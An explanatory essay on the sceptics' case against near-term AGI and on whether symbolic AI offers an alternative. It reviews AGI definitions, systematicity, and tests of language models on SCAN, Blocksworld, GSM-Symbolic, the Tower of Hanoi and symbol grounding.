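# The sceptics' case against near-term AGI, and whether symbolic AI offers an alternative

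## What the dispute is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with roughly the same range of abilities as a human being. It could work on almost any problem that a person can, unlike a chess program, which can only play chess. OpenAI, Anthropic and several other companies are trying to build one. They have put most of their effort into large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from huge amounts of text.

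Some prominent researchers doubt that this approach will lead to AGI, or that anyone will build it soon. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks, and left Meta in late 2025 to start his own company. Richard Sutton won the 2024 award for his part in developing reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. François Chollet co-founded ARC Prize, a foundation that uses puzzles to measure how well AI systems learn. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, studies automated planning. The five agree less than their reputation as sceptics suggests, and they disagree most about whether symbolic AI, the older way of building intelligent machines, has something that language models lack.

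The dispute between the two traditions dates from the 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College that gave the field its name, as Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) recounts. The symbolic camp wanted to write the rules of reasoning by hand, and its early Logic Theorist program proved 38 theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. The connectionists wanted networks of artificial neurons to learn from examples. Symbolic AI led for about four decades and peaked commercially in the 1980s with expert systems, which encoded a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. Many researchers had dismissed neural networks by around 2012, when graphics processors made it practical to train them on far more data. In World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI “Reasoning”*, a conversation with the physicist Brian Greene, Marcus recalls responding to a *New York Times* report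 on the breakthrough about a day later with a *New Yorker* piece, in which he warned that the networks would still be poor at abstraction and formal reasoning.

### How a language model produces text

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers by multiplying and adding them through many layers. The result depends on adjustable values called weights, and a large language model has billions of them.

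Training starts from random weights. The network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that might come next (a token may be a word or part of one). Training software compares this output with the actual next token and computes an error, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave that token. If *p* is 0.1, the error is about 2.3; if *p* is 0.9, it is about 0.1. The software then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the procedure over trillions of tokens. A further stage usually follows. The model attempts tasks, people or automatic tests score the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

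To write an answer, the trained model computes probabilities for the next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Many recent models write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before answering. The weights normally stay fixed throughout, so what a user tells the model affects its output only as part of the text it continues.

Marcus describes the result as an approximation of how people use words. He compares it with an exercise that was familiar by the 1960s, in which text is generated from the frequencies of short runs of words. Text based on word pairs is recognisable as English, and it looks better with runs of three words, and better again with seven. The comparison is helpful, but it leaves out how neural networks handle new text. A table of seven-word runs has no entry for a run that never occurred in the source text, whereas a neural network can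 compute a probability for any input, because it represents words as lists of numbers and words with similar uses get similar lists. Language models can therefore handle sentences that nobody has written. One of the main points in dispute is how far the input can differ from the training text before the answers become unreliable.

### How a symbolic program reaches a conclusion

A symbolic program works on explicit statements that a person can read. Suppose that a programmer has supplied two facts and one rule:

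```
parent(Ana, Ben)
parent(Ben, Carla)
if parent(X, Y) and parent(Y, Z) then grandparent(X, Z)
```

X, Y and Z are variables that can each stand for any name. To find Carla's grandparents, the program sets Z to Carla and looks for a fact of the form parent(Y, Carla). It finds parent(Ben, Carla), so it sets Y to Ben. It then looks for parent(X, Ben), finds parent(Ana, Ben), and concludes grandparent(Ana, Carla). In a larger family, the program would have to search by following one possible parent, backing up at a dead end, and trying the next.

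If the facts and the rule are true, so is the conclusion. The rule works for any names, and anyone can inspect the steps. But the program can't use "Ana raised Ben" until someone writes a rule that connects raising a child with being its parent. Someone must then decide how to handle aunts and foster parents, who can also raise children.

A language model can be given the same problem in ordinary prose. After "Ana is Ben's mother and Ben is Carla's father, so Ana is Carla's", it will almost certainly produce "grandmother". Training on many sentences about families has set its weights so that "grandmother" gets a high probability after words like these, although the grandparent rule is not written anywhere in the model. The model also produces "grandmother" rather than "grandfather", for which the symbolic program would need more facts and another rule, and it can interpret looser wording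 such as "Ana raised Ben". However, its answer is not guaranteed to be correct. Current models have no trouble with two facts about a family, but the sceptics worry about long chains of such steps and about problems in an unfamiliar form.

Proof checkers apply the symbolic method to mathematics. A person or an AI system writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and the checker tests each step against fixed rules of logic. Checking a proof is far easier than discovering one because the checker doesn't have to work out which steps lead to the result. A language model can propose the steps, and the checker can reject the invalid ones.

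Such combinations are called neuro-symbolic AI. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes a division of labour in which neural networks recognise patterns and classical techniques help with planning and reasoning. In the conversation with Greene, he also counts the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and permissions, as symbolic AI. His reason is that it consists of loops, conditions and program interpreters, though many engineers would call it ordinary software.

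### What would count as AGI

There is no agreed definition of AGI, and the same system can qualify under one definition and fail under another. OpenAI defines it as a machine that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The German trade publication etailment reports this definition along with a complaint from the technology site Golem.de that the wording is so broad that a bookkeeping program would meet parts of it. The complaint is exaggerated, since bookkeeping is one kind of work and the definition requires most kinds, but it does show that OpenAI's definition measures usefulness and ignores how a system comes by its abilities. Taken literally, the definition sets a high bar, because nursing, cooking and bricklaying are all economically valuable and software alone does none of them.

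ARC Prize measures learning instead. Its definition, restated in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, is the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that had mastered every existing profession would still fail if it needed far more practice than a person to learn a new one. LeCun similarly defines intelligence as the ability to solve new problems, and cites the psychologist Jean Piaget's idea that people show intelligence when they have to act without the relevant knowledge. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels in ARC Prize's newest set of unfamiliar games. That is strong evidence about games of that type, but the definition covers many other skills.

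In November 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, defined AGI more narrowly in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, as an AI as good as most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He leaves out physical work and dealings with other people, and concedes that this excludes most jobs. After trying Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, he judged it "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", because it still performs well below an expert in parts of many tasks.

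Some sceptics see economic and test-based definitions of AGI as a retreat from its original meaning. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that the term originally meant robust, flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including new ones, and that commercial incentives have helped to weaken it. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 account of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across many environments. They may well be right about the history, but it provides no way to judge when AGI has arrived. Legg and Hutter's measure adds up an agent's success over all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones, but does not specify what score counts as human-level. Anyone who wants to decide whether a system is AGI has to choose a threshold, as OpenAI, ARC Prize and Mollick have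 each done.

### Three separate claims

Much of the confusion in the debate comes from running together three claims that can be true or false independently:

- Language models alone will not become AGI.
- AGI is not close by any route.
- Reaching AGI requires symbolic methods.

If the only missing piece were the ability to keep learning after training, and a laboratory added it next year without hand-written rules, AGI would arrive soon and without help from symbolic AI, even though language models alone had fallen short. Marcus makes two of the claims separately in the headline of *Game over. AGI is not imminent*, where he also denies that language models are the "royal road" to AGI.

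All five researchers doubt that language models alone will suffice, but for different reasons. LeCun told *Wired* that the models would become more useful for writing code but would not lead to human-level intelligence "at all", according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. On stage in Paris in June 2026, he allowed that better language models might be one path, though a slow one, as Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports. By July he was again saying that they were useful but would not lead to real intelligence, in an appearance described by Dina (2026) in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. Sutton objects that the models do not learn on the job. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him in 2025, summarised his position in a text that Kim (2025) reposted in *Father of RL thinks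 LLMs are a dead end*, saying that continual learning will need a new architecture however large the models grow. Chollet has complained that OpenAI set progress towards AGI back by five to ten years, a remark that Afifi-Sabet (2026) reports in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, under a headline about the industry's overindulgence in language models. Kambhampati's criticism is more limited. He has argued for some years that admirers of chains of thought overrate them, as Marcus relates in Communications of the ACM's *A knockout blow for LLMs*. That is a reason not to rely on a language model alone, but it has no bearing on how soon some other design might succeed.

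These doubts were common well beyond the five. In a survey of 475 specialists by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025, 76% thought it unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce general intelligence, according to Infobae. The survey predates the large advances of 2026, and its meaning depends on what "current approaches" covers. Marcus criticises "pure" language models, but he calls Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the most impressive thing he has seen, because he considers its harness symbolic. Sutton likewise criticises "ordinary" generative AI, which does not evaluate its own output while running, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. Both men could be right about the bare model without having said much about the products that companies now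 sell.

The sceptics disagree more about timing. "Near-term" usually means within a few years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. He meant a system with uneven abilities that could do almost any intellectual task on a computer, which is closer to Mollick's definition than to OpenAI's. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had already arrived, but he meant an agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars.

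In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, Marcus says he expects the remaining problems, including reasoning about time and space and building structured representations from raw data, to take at least a decade to solve. LeCun has made a much weaker forecast, ruling out only "a country of geniuses in a data center next year". IBM's Japanese-language profile *AIに学習を教えた男によれば、人間レベルの知能は思っているよりも近い* reports that in 2025 Sutton put the chance of human-level AI at one in four within five years and one in two within fifteen, so he hardly belongs among those who think AGI is remote.

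When ARC Prize released its ARC-AGI-3 games in March 2026, the best models scored below 1%. Chollet said at the time that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. By November the best score had passed 80% with the same minimal harness. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* also reports Chollet's argument that a true AGI should need no task-specific human guidance, so gains from hand-built strategies would not have impressed him.

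The five disagree most sharply about whether AGI needs symbolic methods. Marcus says outright that it does, though he has never proposed going back to symbols alone. Kambhampati has proposed systems in which a language model suggests plans and separate programs check them. Chollet favours neural networks that guide a search for small programs, which also puts him nearer to Marcus than to Sutton.

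LeCun's company is building world models, which are internal representations that let a system predict what will happen next, including after its own actions. He wants machines to learn these models from cameras, robots and other sensors. Like Marcus, he wants AI systems to plan and reason, but he expects them to learn these abilities without anyone writing the rules.

Sutton's opposition is a matter of principle. His 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power beat methods that build in human knowledge. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls language models both a positive and a negative example of that lesson, because they used enormous computing power but depend on a finite stock of human writing. The agents he now wants to build would start with no specialist knowledge. He does not object to prior knowledge itself,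 but says that people who favour it have tended in practice to neglect learning. He does not object to formal checks either, and credits systems including Claude Code and AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's mathematics program, with real discovery because a test or a proof checker can separate their good ideas from their bad ones.

Marcus regards some of the same systems as evidence for his own view. When Sutton criticised language models in 2025, Marcus welcomed him as an ally in *Game over for pure LLMs*, but noted that they agreed more about the problems than the solutions. Sutton would put more weight on reinforcement learning, while Marcus favoured neuro-symbolic methods and innate constraints. Marcus thought it quite likely that AI would need some of both.

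## The argument that language models do not reason robustly

Marcus's case for symbols rests on an argument he has made, with few changes, since the 1990s. It has three premises. General intelligence needs rules that apply to any instance, however unfamiliar. Neural networks learn patterns that hold near their training data and become unreliable further away. More data and larger networks widen the region where the patterns hold, but never turn them into rules. If all three are true, making language models bigger will not produce AGI, meaning a system with a person's breadth and flexibility, and something else will have to supply the rules.

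Sceptics accept that language models often reach correct conclusions, but predict that this success will be brittle. Someone who understands long multiplication can multiply numbers of any length, given enough paper and time, whether the numbers count apples or lorries. Researchers have therefore tested models by changing details that should not matter to anyone who understands the rule, such as the names of the objects, or by making problems longer without changing the method.

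### Systematicity

In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that the mind is not a neural network, at least at the level of thoughts. They started from the observation that any native English speaker who knows how to say that John loves the girl also knows how to say that the girl loves John. They used the term systematicity for the way the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others.

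Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted knowing a language with learning one from a phrase book. A tourist could memorise the sentence "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because each entry is independent of the others. With a grammar, if "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases and "loves" is a transitive verb, one rule for combining them yields four sentences, including "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". Applying the same reasoning to thought, they argued that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, so the two thoughts must have the same parts in a different arrangement, and the mind must work on structured symbols.

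Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could be systematic if it implemented a symbol system, as the circuits of an ordinary computer do, but they argued that the symbols would then explain the behaviour and the network would only be the hardware. This makes their thesis hard to refute by experiment, because a defender can say that any network that passes a test of systematicity implements a symbol system.

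Fodor and Pylyshyn also distinguished between having a rule and being able to carry it out, which matters for later tests of language models. Most people struggle with "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", although it obeys the rules of English. They put this down to limited memory and attention, and pointed out that people often do better with more time or with pencil and paper. Anyone who accepts this explanation for people's errors has to consider it for machines' errors too.

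### A network that copies only even numbers

Marcus tested the argument with an experiment. In his doctoral work with the psychologist Steven Pinker, he had compared neural networks with children learning the English past tense. In the World Science Festival conversation, he recalls that adults readily say Yeltsin "out-Gorbacheved" Gorbachev, although English has no similar verb, whereas the networks depended on similarity to verbs in their training data. *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998) gives a simpler example of the human ability. People who hear "if glork then frum", and then "glork", can infer "frum" without knowing what either word means.

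He tested small networks on one of the simplest rules there is, f(x) = x, in which the output repeats the input. As he told Hoffmann, in *Not on the Best Path*, he wrote the numbers in binary and trained the networks on even ones only. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so with four digits the training examples look like this:

```
0010 → 0010
0100 → 0100
1010 → 1010
```

After training, such a network can correctly copy unseen even numbers, such as 1110 (fourteen). But if the input is 1111 (fifteen), it outputs 1110.

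The failure follows from how the network learns. Each output digit has its own unit with its own weights. The correct final digit was 0 in every training example, so training pushed the last unit towards 0 whatever the input was. A standard training step changes a weight by −ηδx, where η sets the size of the step, δ is the error signal at the receiving unit and x is the incoming value. The last input digit was always 0, so the weights leading from it never changed. They still had their random starting values when a 1 finally appeared in that position. The other three output units had learned to copy, but that learning did not carry over to the last unit.

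The answer 1110 is consistent with the examples, which fit "copy the first three digits and write 0" as well as they fit "copy everything". Marcus (2003) acknowledges this, but replies that few if any people would choose the odder rule. The experiment therefore shows which rule this type of network tends to learn when its data fit more than one, and a designer can change that tendency without writing down any rule for copying. For example, if the same small set of weights processes every digit, whatever the network learns about the first digit also applies to the last. Language models apply the same weights at every position in a text, and they can easily copy arbitrary strings of digits.

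Marcus limited his 1998 conclusion to the kinds of network that were popular at the time, and suggested that it might not apply to an architecture that implements symbol manipulation. But in the interview with Hoffmann, he extended the conclusion to today's much larger networks. He said these networks approximate a function near their training examples, which is different from learning the function.

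### From SCAN to meta-learning

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested systematicity in 2018. They created SCAN, an artificial language of 20,910 commands, each paired with a sequence of actions. "Jump twice", for example, means JUMP JUMP. They trained recurrent networks, then the standard design for language, on a random 80% of the commands. The best networks got more than 99% of the rest right.

The networks did much worse when the training data left out particular combinations. In one test, the data included "jump" only as a command on its own, but included many longer commands with other verbs, such as "walk twice" and "run twice". A child who knows what "jump" and "walk twice" mean can work out "jump twice". The best network got 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right. In another test, the networks trained on sequences of up to 22 actions and then had to produce sequences of 24 to 48. The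 best network got about 21% right.

Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, still cite the SCAN paper as evidence that neural networks struggle with composite reasoning. But Lake and Baroni themselves answered it in *Nature* in 2023. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on a long series of small tasks in which the meanings of words kept changing. This method, known as meta-learning, gave the network practice in working out a new word from a few examples and combining it with others. On a test with nonsense words, 25 people gave the right response about 81% of the time, and the network did about as well and made similar mistakes. The same method cut errors on SCAN's "jump" test to below 1%, but it did not solve the problem of longer sequences.

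This is good evidence that a network can combine words systematically without anyone building in symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn could still save their theory of the mind by saying that the network had come to implement a symbol system, but that would give engineers no reason to write the symbols by hand.

### Planning with disguised names

Kambhampati's group used Blocksworld, a standard exercise in automated planning in which the planner rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time, always from the top of a stack. In 2023, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 600 such problems, each with a worked example, and it produced a valid plan for about 34% of them. They then disguised the problems by giving the actions and relations unrelated names, so that picking up a block became "attack". GPT-4's score fell to about 4%, although the change wouldn't affect a conventional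 planning program, which doesn't use the names' meanings.

In 2024, the group repeated the test with OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model (a language model trained further to write a long chain of thought). It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. On larger problems that needed between 20 and 40 steps, it solved about 24%. Its sensitivity to names is hard to reconcile with a general planning method, but its improvement over earlier models on the disguised problems is just as hard to explain if models only recall familiar plans. In 2025, Augusto Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-5 rivalled LAMA, a well-known planning program, on problems of the kind used in planning competitions. Disguised names still lowered the scores of every language model they tested, but by less than earlier studies had reported.

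By April 2026, researchers could take success on ordinary Blocksworld for granted and ask how a model achieved it. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that the length of Gemini 3 Pro's chain of thought grew in proportion to the complexity of the plan. In that chain of thought, the model listed the blocks on top of each block it needed and dealt with them in order. The paper concludes that the model was carrying out a step-by-step algorithm.

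Kambhampati doubts that a model's written reasoning reliably shows what it is doing. In 2025, his lab replaced a model's correct reasoning steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and the model's performance on a formal reasoning task did not suffer, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). He suspects that models perform "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning, and that the intermediate text mainly makes it easier to produce a plausible solution. The growing length of Gemini's chain of thought is some evidence against him, but it isn't conclusive, because a longer plan takes more words to write down however the model produces it.

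### Arithmetic with an extra clause

In October 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published a similar test for arithmetic, called GSM-Symbolic. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of school word problems, and produced 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Many smaller models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, but GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, scored about 95% on both.

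The larger effect came from adding a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and gave 185. Accuracy on such problems fell by up to 65% for the weakest models and by about 17.5% for o1-preview.

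Marcus told Hoffmann that Apple's paper showed "basically" the same thing as his own networks, which work close to the training set and break down far from it. The kiwi problem fits that description only loosely. Its extra clause leaves the arithmetic just as familiar but breaks a convention of school problems, that nearly every number has a use. Children rely on this convention too. Many pupils who are told that a shepherd has 125 sheep and 5 dogs, and are then asked how old the shepherd is, calculate an answer. The kiwi problem shows that models had learned such conventions along with the arithmetic, and that the stronger models relied on them less.

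### The Tower of Hanoi

The most disputed experiment appeared in June 2025 in *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They worried that models had already seen the standard mathematics tests during training. For example, models scored lower on the 2025 edition of an American mathematics contest than on the 2024 edition, although human contestants scored higher. The team therefore chose four puzzles whose size they could adjust, and wrote simulators to check every move.

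One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the player moves the top *n* − 1 to the third peg, moves the largest, and then moves the *n* − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

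Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, nearly every time. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their accuracy soon fell to around zero. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. Ordinary language models matched or beat the reasoning models on the easiest puzzles but did worse on harder ones, until both kinds failed. As the puzzles neared the size at which the reasoning models collapsed, those models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of room to write more. They also failed at about the same size when the prompt contained the algorithm for solving the puzzle and they only had to follow it.

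Critics objected almost at once. The programmer Simon Willison noted that a large enough puzzle makes a model exceed its output limit, which was 64,000 tokens. At about ten tokens a move, 12 disks need some 41,000 tokens and 13 need 82,000. Apple's prompt also required the complete list of moves in both the chain of thought and the answer, which may have put even 12 disks out of reach. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But output limits can't explain the failures at eight disks, where the solution has 255 moves and the first mistake came at around the fortieth.

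A second objection exposed a plain error. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is present. The boat held three people in the larger puzzles, so six or more pairs could not cross, but the original paper counted these cases as failures. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) criticised Apple for not checking that its puzzles had solutions, and the revised paper leaves the impossible cases out. Alex Lawsen, who published the comment, credited Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. Marcus later called the comment error-ridden and a joke that many people had taken seriously, but it was right about River Crossing. Apple replied that most models already failed with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves.

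The comment also reported that models could write a short program to print the solution for 15 disks. Shojaee and colleagues answered that such programs are probably in the training data, and compared the test to a mathematics exam in which the teacher wants to see whether a student can integrate by hand. That is a fair reason to exclude code from an experiment on what the model can do by itself. But they also asked how a model that can't reliably follow a sequence of steps could write complex code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already popular with programmers at the time, and agents have since transformed software engineering, as Quanta Magazine notes. Writing programs evidently depends less on being able to recite hundreds of moves than the Apple team supposed.

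Marcus conceded in his first essay on the paper that many people would also go wrong on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, but replied that we invented computers to do such tedious work reliably. This is a good argument for solving the puzzle with a conventional program, but a weaker one about AGI, because it holds the machine to a standard that human intelligence doesn't meet.

### Why a small error rate looks like a collapse

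The suddenness of the collapse proves less than it seems to. Suppose that a model makes each move correctly with probability *p*, whatever has happened before. It then completes the puzzle with probability *p* raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1:

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
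| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0% | 2% | 66% |

A constant error rate thus looks like a sudden collapse when accuracy is plotted against the number of disks. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, give the same formula, but they also propose that accuracy should decline gradually in a model with genuine algorithmic reasoning, and that an abrupt collapse is a sign of pattern matching. By their own formula, accuracy would also collapse in a model that applied the right algorithm and made one error in every thousand moves.

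Some of Apple's results don't fit a constant error rate, and these are better evidence for the sceptics. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make more than 100 correct moves with ten disks, but it made a mistake before the fiftieth move with 12, although the rules are the same. In River Crossing, it made only about four correct moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that examples of River Crossing with more pairs are rarer on the web, so the models' training data may have included few of them. If so, familiarity predicted success better than the length of the solution did, as we would expect if Marcus is right.

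### Results from 2026

In April 2026, Marcus claimed that new work had vindicated Apple. Timothy Duggan and colleagues at Tufts University had tested vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, on a Tower of Hanoi made of blocks. The best model solved the three-block version 34% of the time and never solved the four-block version, which had not appeared in training. A hybrid of neural networks and a symbolic planner solved the three-block version 95% of the time and the four-block version 78% of the time, and used far less energy.

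This result is a clear success for the hybrid but weak support for Apple's claim about language models. Four blocks take 15 moves, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already write out 31 moves almost without error, so the robot models must have failed for some reason other than the limit Apple had found. Marcus himself notes that the hybrid was purpose-built, and that a general system would have to determine on its own what each new problem requires.

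In a closer comparison, Utsho and colleagues tested six models on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty, using a program to check the answers. GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of the tests and Gemini 3 Pro over 70%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Apple had also used, broke down much earlier. The average score fell most steeply between the third and fourth levels. Performance also varied in ways that are hard to predict. GPT-5 Pro solved logic problems up to the sixth level but failed the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, which Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed. No model solved the fifth level of a puzzle about measuring water with two jugs.

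Some of the failures may be clerical errors. The checking program rejected any answer with a formatting mistake, and four of the six models failed even the easiest Sudoku, which they received as a string of 81 characters. GPT-5 Pro solved that puzzle but none of the harder ones, which is odd because it did well on logic problems, and any Sudoku can be rewritten as a logic problem. The Sudoku results may depend as much on reading and writing long strings as on reasoning.

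The study also does not cover the newest models. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine in July 2026 that a quirk of training had caused Apple's results, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have it. He offered no figures, and said it would be interesting to revisit the experiments. GPT-5 Pro is older than GPT-5.5, so Utsho and colleagues' results neither confirm nor refute his claim.

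Other researchers have tried to separate knowing a procedure from carrying it out. *LEAD* (2026) gives the model the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and forbids external tools. The model must write each move and the resulting position, which distinguishes a badly chosen move from a mistake in tracking the disks. In one setup, the model sees only the current position and produces a single move, so its earlier steps can't interfere.

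In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at the company Cognizant used the same kind of division to solve a puzzle with 20 disks. They supplied the strategy, asked a small OpenAI model for one move at a time, and chose each move by a vote among repeated answers. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The model could therefore apply the rule to positions it had almost certainly never seen. To do so a million times in a row, it needed ordinary software to store the position and count the votes. Marcus would call this software symbolic, but it contains nothing resembling a theory of reasoning.

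### How far the premises hold

It is hard to deny that a generally intelligent system must often behave as if it followed rules that apply to any instance. Belle and Marcus argue that logical reasoning has to survive the substitution of one symbol for another, and draw the stronger conclusion that a logical solver separate from the language model is unavoidable. This doesn't follow, because the premise doesn't specify what mechanism must produce the behaviour, and Lake and Baroni's network handled substitutions of this kind without a separate solver.

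The claim that networks are reliable only near their training data has the most evidence. In 2025, disguising the names in planning problems still lowered models' scores, and success on one type of puzzle poorly predicted success on another. These weaknesses, along with errors in long procedures that must be completed in one pass, are the ones that have persisted in tested models working without tools. But researchers have no agreed measure of "near". In June 2025, Marcus cited poor results on contest problems that were only hours old, and concluded in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* that models are suspect on anything but familiar problems. A month later, reasoning models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new problems every year, and in May 2026 one solved a famous open problem in mathematics. Sceptics can say that these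 problems were near the training data in some abstract way, but that would make the limit far looser than their claim first suggested. Kambhampati's version is easier to test. He told Quanta Magazine that Apple had exposed an "inference horizon", a limit on how many steps a model's training allows it to follow, and that newer models seem to have extended it unevenly.

The premise about scale has held up worst. On the disguised Blocksworld problems, the best score rose from about 4% to 53% between GPT-4 and o1-preview. Sceptics can fairly point out that the gain came largely from a new kind of training and that larger networks alone might not have produced it. But Kambhampati himself says that reasoning models are language models with more specific training and "no extra magic", so the improvement came in the kind of system that sceptics had considered incapable of it.

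Better training has reduced the errors without eliminating them, and how much the reduction helps depends on the task. In the Tower of Hanoi, every added disk doubles the work, so a model that makes a tenth as many errors per move can handle only about three more disks. When the work grows in proportion to the input, as in checking a longer contract, the same improvement lets the model handle ten times as much before an error becomes likely.

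## The argument that language models lack grounding and a model of the world

A system could apply rules flawlessly and still have nothing that connects its symbols to the things they stand for. Some sceptics think that language models lack this connection because they learn mainly from text, and that more text won't supply it.

Sceptics who raise this objection claim that text alone cannot give words meaning by connecting them to the world. They also claim that text alone cannot teach a system to predict how the world behaves, such as what happens to a full glass when someone tilts the table. Either claim could be true without the other, since a weather simulation can predict storms without using words, and most people know what "hurricane" means but cannot predict a hurricane's path.

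### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each definition leads to more unfamiliar characters, and the learner never finds out what any of them mean. Harnad thought the task was difficult but possible for someone who already spoke another language, since scholars have deciphered ancient languages by drawing on their own language and experience of the world. He thought it was impossible for someone learning a first language. He called this the symbol grounding problem, and grounding is now the usual term for the connection between a word and what it stands for.

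Harnad was writing about symbolic AI. A program that works out Carla's grandparents from facts such as parent(Ana, Ben) only compares the shapes of its symbols. If a programmer replaced "parent" with "q7" throughout, the program would draw the same conclusions, and only the people who wrote it would know that the rule was about families. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) distinguishes Harnad's problem from the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook and understands nothing. Searle aimed his argument at neural networks as well, whereas Harnad aimed his only at systems of symbols. Any objection to language models based on Harnad's problem therefore applies at least as strongly to hand-written rules, including the millions in Cyc, a long-running attempt to write down common sense.

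Harnad's remedy was a hybrid system. A neural network would learn from sensory data to recognise horses and stripes, and the system could then define a zebra as a horse with stripes. Someone who had seen horses and stripes but never a zebra could recognise one from that definition. Marcus also favours hybrids, but Harnad's proposal does not clearly support his. In Harnad's design the network supplies the meaning, and he denied that the result would contain an independent symbolic module. Belle and Marcus want a logical solver separate from the language model, which is much closer to what Harnad rejected.

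### The octopus

Language models also learn words from other words. The computational linguists Bender and Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. They defined form as marks, sounds or bytes, and meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which usually concerns something outside language.

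Bender and Koller imagined two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages by underwater telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It manages small talk. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can't build one, because it doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, but it gets away with replying "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, and the octopus can't give a useful answer.

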